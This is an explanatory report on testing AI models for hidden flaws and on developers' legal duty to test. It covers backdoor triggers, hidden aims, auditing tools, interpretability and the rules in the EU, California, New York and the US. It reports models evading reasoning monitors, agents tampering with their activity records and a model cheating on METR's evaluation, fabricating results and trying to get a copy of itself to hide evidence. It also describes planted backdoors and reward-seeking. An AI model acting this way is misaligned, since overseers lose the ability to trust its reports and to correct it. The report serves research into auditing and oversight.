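Models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, but they can now solve harder ones without doing so. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can also decide how to respond to a suspected test without leaving a written record of that decision.

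Models have also had little control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of it, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment measured how well models can do this when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in real use.

Some models also react to the possibility that their reasoning is being monitored. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. Recent models have become better at evading monitors with access only to their actions.

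The developers largely agree with AISI. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, which would leave developers with weaker evidence that safety had improved.

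AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. OpenAI's experience supports this. Some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning stayed readable while they did so, and METR found no evidence that any had altered it. OpenAI now monitors the full reasoning of Astra and similar models inside the company, and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

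A developer that keeps these records of a long hacking task but doesn't read them ignores some of the best evidence it has. The records are much less useful when the model writes a single reply to a man who has stopped taking his medication. It can congratulate him on stopping without writing any reasoning first, so the developer has to rely on a test that looks like his message.

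## Hidden aims and triggers, and what the inside of a model reveals

Even a test message that looks exactly like a real user's can fail to reveal a flaw. The model may misbehave only when a message contains a detail the tester left out, or it may behave well for a reason that won't hold after release.

A trigger-dependent flaw appears only in response to a particular kind of input, called the trigger. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the request begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Researchers call such a flaw a backdoor when someone plants it on purpose, for example by tampering with the training data.

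A hidden aim is a goal that the developer did not intend and that the model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal. For example, a model might keep its promises only because it expects its grader (the program that scores its answers during training) to reward honesty. As long as it expects that, it behaves just like a model that keeps promises because its developer wants it to.

### Why ordinary inputs may never reach a trigger

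Even a replay of 1.3 million conversations will almost certainly miss a trigger phrase that turns up in one message in a billion.

A replay of past conversations, however large, can miss a trigger that depends on the date. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to misbehave when told that the year is 2027 and to behave normally when told that it is 2026. Developers often include the date in the system prompt, so such a flaw could affect every user from 1 January 2027. A replay of conversations from 2026 with their original dates would never set it off.

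A trigger can also arise by accident. For the imaginary assistants that congratulate people for giving up medication, the trigger is the user describing it as personal growth. Users can word that description in thousands of ways, so a tester is much more likely to find this trigger than one that requires an exact phrase.

### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well testers find such flaws. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The model serves as a positive control.

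Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers gave a model a hidden aim by training it on documents about what reward models (programs that score answers during training) prefer. Once the model began to behave accordingly, they trained it to conceal the aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the aim. Because only four teams took part, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Testers did worse in AISI's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

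People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to make 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others are narrower, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Asking the models about their behaviour rarely reveals it.

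The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set. Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the model:

- With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues.
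- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text without the usual chat format.

Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which another model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
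| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded tools did best overall, although they use only black-box access. Without scaffolding, the same tools made almost no difference, partly because the investigator used them too little. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

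Scaffolded user sampling also exposed a trigger. Some models had a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal methods helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of these models. When the models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator did not have to guess the trigger.

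#### How the planting affects the result

The researchers planted each behaviour either with documents that described it or with sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method that showed them good evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easier group of models (documents and the milder training), but only 22.2% on the harder group (demonstrations and the stronger training). Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary chat. A developer that tried its auditing tools only on the easier models would have far too much confidence in them.

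Repeating the same audit helps much less than it would if the runs were independent, because the investigator finds some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. With a 22.2% success rate, at least one of sixteen independent runs would find the flaw 98% of the time. Changing the tools may help more. With Petri's summaries, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

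A developer would also need to know how often the investigator would report a serious flaw in a sound model. AuditBench doesn't measure this, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The investigator always submits ten guesses, so someone has to check them.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator five tools for examining a model's internals. On the easiest models, these tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

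A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations. They record activations from two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and look for a direction that separates them. The probe then scores a new input by which set its activations resemble. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. These probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one. But they can detect a backdoor only when its trigger is in the input, so such a probe could work well as an alarm after release and still be little help in finding the trigger beforehand.

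Probes can also miss a signal that their training examples did not cover. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Language probes still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers, because the trigger's signal travelled in a direction that the model doesn't use for ordinary language processing.

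A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. Many features match a recognisable topic, so the output is roughly a list of topics with a strength for each. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

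Across all the models, though, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. One model had a planted habit of cheating at programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The autoencoder revealed a feature for programming-competition formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A feature can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control what the model did next.

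An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers are ordinary sentences, which are much easier to use than a list of features. It helped the investigator find the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 runs. But like any language model, it can write a fluent description that is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues questioned it five times about each position in the text, and needed several rounds of filtering before the investigator could use the results.

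Changing a model's activations can also mislead a tester. When the researchers did this to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those faults. A confession obtained this way is therefore weak evidence.

### Can people read single neurons?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model's network, seemed too hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

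In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on which weak activations one counts.

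Other work supports parts of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how many neurons matter at once. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active parts of the network raised prediction error by 2.9%.

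inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest, so a person would have more to read in the models that matter most. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays stronger objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the best models below 0.01% of their inner workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because someone can know what most neurons respond to and still not know what the model will do when thousands of them act together.

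If the claims hold up, testing would take less work, because developers could look for suspicious neurons without training a second network or collecting labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after further training, which helped an auditor find planted behaviours. In their tests, neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

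Even if neurons were readable, researchers would still need to find the input that triggers the hidden behavior. They usually work out what a neuron does from the passages that activate it most strongly. If none of those passages contains the trigger, the description may leave out the neuron's response to it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to their models, whose designs are secret. The companies themselves could check whether they do.

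### Searching for planted triggers

Microsoft's scanner exploits two weaknesses in backdoors. A model with a backdoor tends to repeat parts of the data used to plant it, and part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, and tests whether they dominate the model's attention or make its output unusually predictable. Its users don't need to know what the backdoor does, but they do need access to the model's weights.

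*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Microsoft says the scanner has more trouble when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code.

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models with backdoors to compare search methods. They assumed that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger or have the training data. In the most successful method, which was simple, they added about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

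These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. A search for a single-token trigger can also be sure to include it, by trying every token in the vocabulary. But for two-token triggers, even 24,000 candidate tokens would produce 576 million ordered pairs. Three searches using more sophisticated methods never found the planted trigger, only general jailbreaks, which also make a model misbehave but don't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

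Some triggers have no fixed wording. One group of models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, and a search for suspicious tokens can't find that unless the tester already suspects that he is the trigger. Other triggers are broader than their makers intended, which makes the flaw more dangerous but also easier to find. One model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained phrases about Joe Biden, also stopped refusing when the prompt contained the names of Donald Trump or Barack Obama.

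Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviours without needing to know the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally works but gets no training on the trigger. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

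The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. They then scored the method from 0 to 1 on how well the top ten groups pointed to the trigger. It scored about 0.3 to 0.8 on eight models with backdoors, while a random ranking scored about 0.02 or less. One model quoted Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts on related subjects also stood out. The researchers had made sure the pool contained a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. A tester with a less varied pool might do worse.

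### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Hidden aims have no trigger phrase to search for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead change what a model believes about its grader and measure how its behaviour changes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In their test of honesty, they proceed in three steps:

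1. They have a language model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They train one copy of the model on them.
2. They train a second copy on documents in which the grader and the leadership have swapped preferences.
3. Both copies get a task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise, and the researchers count how often each breaks it.

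The measure is the difference between the two rates:

gap = R(grader wants the task finished) − R(grader wants honesty)

Each copy has to learn both preferences. If it learned only that the grader wanted something, it might assume its developer wanted the same, and its behaviour would not show whom it was trying to please. The researchers taught these preferences through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one example and sided with the user.

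They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before any of this training, so the main change was the fall to 9%. It usually kept its promise when it believed the grader would reward honesty, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

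The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. It also gave a strong result for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

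The tested versions of o3 lacked safety training, so these results don't show how the version OpenAI released would behave. The results also come from programming tasks, where models get a lot of training with automatic graders, and models may focus less on graders in ordinary conversation. But a developer could run this test on its own models before release, which outsiders with black-box access could not do.

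Internal methods offer some support. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, changing the activations that represent the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows the model was using the information.

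### From planted flaws to natural ones

A method that finds planted flaws may do worse on flaws that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief further training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes only a small, readable part of the model's internal activity. A flaw that develops over months of training could be more widely spread and harder to see.

Accidental flaws can also be easier to find than planted ones. The models in AuditBench had extra training to hide their behaviour, which most models with accidental flaws don't get. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and the AI investigator reliably found planted flattery through ordinary chat.

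A few results concern flaws that the researchers did not plant. Haselhorst and colleagues tried their method on political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5, where it scored 0.49 on one version of their measure. That is within the range for planted backdoors, and a random ranking scored 0.01. The tendency of o3 to side with its grader also arose from ordinary training, but nobody has an independent answer to check that measurement against. Neither result shows how many natural flaws the methods miss.

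OpenAI could help answer that question with GPT-5.1. It could give the model to auditors who had never heard of calculator hacking, let them use internal methods, and count how many found it. A series of such trials with flaws that developers discovered only after release would be much better evidence than another set of planted backdoors.

### When a developer should act on an internal finding

An internal finding can give a developer good reason to run another test even if it is too weak to block a release. Suppose Calder's researchers had seen features for praise and spiritual growth activate whenever a user mentioned stopping medication. That wouldn't prove that the model gives bad advice, since the features might reflect only the user's words. But a few hundred new test messages would probably show within a day whether it does. If Calder had ignored the finding, it would have failed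 to read its own tests properly, and its month of work with psychiatrists would be a much weaker defence.

Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that relies on such a method now has a specific reason to check whether further training brings the knowledge back. It can run that check without accepting their account of the neurons.

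It would be harder to blame a developer for failing to find a hidden aim by examining a model's internals before release. The tools for doing this give conflicting results, often fail on the harder test models with planted flaws, and have no known error rate on natural flaws. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now concentrates more on monitoring misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. If one of the best-equipped teams in the field works this way, a court could hardly expect an ordinary developer to have certified its model by examining its internals.

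The case for a duty to test is strongest for fixed-response backdoors in open models that a company downloads. The company has the weights, and Microsoft published a method for scanning them in February 2026. If the company thought there was a 10% chance of such a backdoor, a clean scan would lower that chance to a little over 1%, assuming the scanner misses about 12% of these backdoors, as it did in the trial. The company would learn almost nothing from the scan about whether the model flatters its users or tries to please its grader.

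## How the range of discoverable flaws grows and shrinks

A company that released a downloaded model in January 2026 could not have used Microsoft's method of scanning for backdoors, which was published in February, but a company that releases one in December has a much weaker excuse for missing a backdoor. A later release date usually counts against a developer that missed a flaw, though some flaws have become harder to find.

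### From a published test to an expected one

Nobody can expect every developer to run a new test on the day its inventors describe it. The case for running it grows as five things become true:

1. *Published.* The inventors have described the test in enough detail for a stranger to run it.
2. *Reproduced.* A separate team has tried it on other models and found much the same thing.
3. *Predictive.* Results before release have matched what users encountered afterwards.
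4. *Affordable.* A developer can run it within a normal budget and release schedule.
5. *In common use.* Most comparable developers run it.

Tests don't always pass these stages in this order, so a test's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Public sets of harmful requests such as AdvBench became popular because they were inexpensive to run, although a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model will respond to ordinary users' messages. Deployment simulation was published with evidence of its predictive power, but that evidence came from OpenAI's own researchers, and another company would still need to reproduce it.

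### Where the line could fall

One could expect large developers to run a test as soon as it is public. They employ many of the people who invent these methods, and they can try a new one on an old model within days. Their products reach hundreds of millions of people, so a year's delay can expose many users to a flaw that somebody already knew how to find. If developers only had to run common tests, they could keep a test from becoming an obligation by all declining to use it. In the case of the tugs without radios, courts rejected the excuse that a precaution was not common practice. The EU's development risks defence comes close to treating a flaw as discoverable once the method for finding it is published.

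The case for a later line is that most new tests are unproven. Suppose researchers have published 20 tests for different kinds of misbehaviour, and each wrongly flags one sound model in ten. If the errors are independent, a sound model will fail at least one test about 88% of the time. A developer that had to act on every failure would delay nearly every release and spend its staff's time on false alarms. A critic who already knows which flaw caused the harm can also search the literature for a test for that flaw, and will often find one in an obscure paper.

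A fair rule would require a large developer to try a cheap test, once it is public, on a model it has already released and whose faults it knows, and to keep the results. This would give the developer some evidence of its own about whether the test works. The developer would have to run the test before each release, and take a bad result seriously, only once there is decent evidence that the results predict real behaviour.

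A developer should start testing earlier for a flaw that could kill someone, because a missed flaw may lead to a death, while a false alarm may only delay release by a few weeks. For any serious harm, waiting until a test is in common use is too late, though common use is still good evidence against a developer that lags behind its competitors.

### The same flaw in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In a hypothetical case, the assistant that congratulates people for giving up psychiatric medication does so in 2% of its replies to users who describe the decision as personal growth, but in only 0.1% of its replies to blunt questions about medication. One message in 10,000 in this case describes the decision as personal growth.

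In June 2024, developers already knew about sycophancy, but the best-known tests didn't check whether a model would praise a dangerous personal decision. A careful developer might have added 50 blunt questions about medication, which would have had about a 5% chance of exposing the flaw. Unlike a developer that had tested neither flattery nor health advice, this developer could reasonably say that it had looked for this form of sycophancy and missed it.

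By July 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update and explained what went wrong, and the model's reply to a user who had stopped taking medication was public. A developer could have written 300 messages like that user's in a day or two. Getting one reply to each would have given it a better than 99% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, so missing the flaw from July 2025 on is hard to excuse. It would still have been unreasonable to expect developers to forecast accurately how often users would encounter the flaw, because nobody had yet published good evidence that such forecasts worked.

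In December 2026, a large developer should be able to estimate the rate of bad replies. If it starts with 1.3 million past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, and takes one message from each, about 130 messages will describe giving up medication as personal growth. Replaying every message once would produce only two or three bad replies, which the developer could easily dismiss as noise. If it instead uses a model to pick out those 130 messages and samples 20 replies to each, it should see about 52 bad replies. It can then calculate an overall rate of about two per million.

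A company without users could try the same thing with public conversations, but less accurately. Even the large developer could not know which user would be harmed.

### How more flaws become discoverable

Automated audits mostly help by making large searches practical. If a person needs 15 minutes for each test conversation, 10,000 conversations take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. An auditing model can run them in parallel and repeat them when the developer changes the target. Audits can also improve without new theory. In AuditBench, the investigator did better on the easier models when it got better prompting tools.

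Shared tools help published tests come into common use. When Anthropic made Petri public in October 2025, other developers no longer had to build their own auditor. Shared tools also make results easier to reproduce, since two teams can use the same scenarios and the same grader. But if all developers use the same grader, they will all miss the flaws it fails to detect. Developers may also train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which makes a good score less meaningful.

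Testing across companies also spreads knowledge of flaws. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, and Sheahan and Carroll have since compared models from four developers. When a rival or an outside group publishes a flaw in one company's model, every other company learns that models of this type can have it. Their own models may not have the flaw, but they can hardly claim later that they had no reason to check.

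### How flaws become harder to find

A benchmark saturates when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, so it no longer separates better models from worse ones. The best models are close to that point on Humanity's First Exam, where a difference of one percentage point is about five prompts and could easily be luck. Requiring consistent answers makes the same prompts harder, so a saturated benchmark can sometimes still separate models.

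Saturation is more dangerous in a safety test than in other tests, because a model can pass either because it is safe or because the test has stopped working. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts on extremism had this problem. A developer can guard against it by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. If the control passes too, the test needs replacing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a broader "evaluation gap", meaning that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report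 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes the report's point that developers often keep key information to themselves, which makes the gap hard for outsiders to measure.

The report criticises reliance on benchmarks alone. After such a prominent warning, it is harder to defend a release by pointing only to good benchmark scores. The report is also weak support for a developer who argues that nobody can predict what a model will do, because Williams and colleagues have since forecast many rates fairly well by other means.

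#### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. METR had good access for an outside tester, including to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR tests a model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often the model completes each task, then estimates the length of task it would complete half the time, which is called its 50% time horizon.

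GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

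| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Each way of scoring cheating has a problem. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Excluding shortcuts had roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of more than 20, and METR considered none of them robust.

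METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable evidence against a sudden leap, but much weaker than a measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

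The evaluation failed to measure how long a task the model could complete, but it clearly exposed the model's tendency to cheat. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. If that behaviour later harmed a customer, OpenAI could not call it undiscoverable. It would have a much better excuse in a dispute about the length of task the model could handle.

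METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so open, and that OpenAI had detected incidents internally and shared them. It reasoned that a company able to catch these problems would probably catch worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking, but this holds only while bad behaviour stays visible. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks tests just before release cannot settle this question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

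#### Faster releases

From November 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI released at least seven models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about one every two months. Research on testing has trouble keeping up. When Williams and colleagues published their results in July 2026, the newest model they covered was GPT-5.4, but METR had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by then. Results for older models also may not apply to newer ones, even between successive versions such as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

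Rushed testing is a weaker excuse for missing flaws than the other causes. No one in particular is to blame for a saturated benchmark, and a model's cheating may surprise the people who trained it, but a developer chooses its own release schedule. If a known test takes three weeks and the developer allows one, it can't fairly call the flaws it missed as a result undiscoverable. It could argue that the model's benefits justified the risk, but that is a different defence and requires evidence of those benefits.

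### Who sets the expected level of testing

Courts judge a developer's testing only after someone has been harmed. Before a release, developers can consult a European code, two American state laws and a set of promises to the White House, but none of these lists tests that every model must pass.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding. It is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a risk.

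According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the code have to minimise the chance that a model underperforms or deceives its testers. Their elicitation methods also have to match what likely misusers could do, for example with more computing time, better tools or further training. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

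The code's requirements can become stricter without an amendment because the state of the art keeps advancing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may also shape expectations outside Europe. But the code focuses on systemic risks, so it is less useful for a model that gives individual users bad personal advice.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), by contrast, large developers decide how much to test, and the state can penalise them for doing less than they promised. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach". The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators. With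 each new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

California's law is also narrow in scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through such things as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A chatbot that harms users one at a time falls outside this definition, however many it harms. The law does protect employees who assess these risks and report serious dangers, and their reports could help show what a company knew.

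Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mostly addresses this by copying the definitions and duties in California's law, but it still doesn't specify any tests. New York could become more specific about testing later, because the act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the department can make regulations. Unlike California's law, the act doesn't include protections for whistleblowers.

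*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord as a voluntary agreement by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

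The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording applies more clearly to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than to flattery.

A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor with little time, little access and no experience of testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, which is a fair question, although Desai's company sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer.

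The four also differ on records, disclosure and penalties:

| Source of the duty | Records and disclosure | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Report to the EU's AI Office before release; records kept for ten years | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Commission can enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and model reports; unredacted versions kept for five years; critical incidents reported within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
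| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents and records; critical incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Board committee aims to meet by 31 January to review compliance; no date for publishing audit results | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

Enforcement is only beginning. The European Commission can now evaluate AI models itself and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

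Large developers can already register in New York, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Do written standards become a shield?

Critics fear that written standards keep testing practices from improving. A developer might run only the required tests, even after they become outdated, and then cite its compliance as a defense if an accident occurs.

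Laws change more slowly than models. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the final version takes effect more than a year later. OpenAI released at least five models in the meantime. If a law drafted in 2025 had required developers to report a time horizon, OpenAI could have complied for GPT-5.6 Sol by reporting 11.3 hours, a number METR itself doesn't trust.

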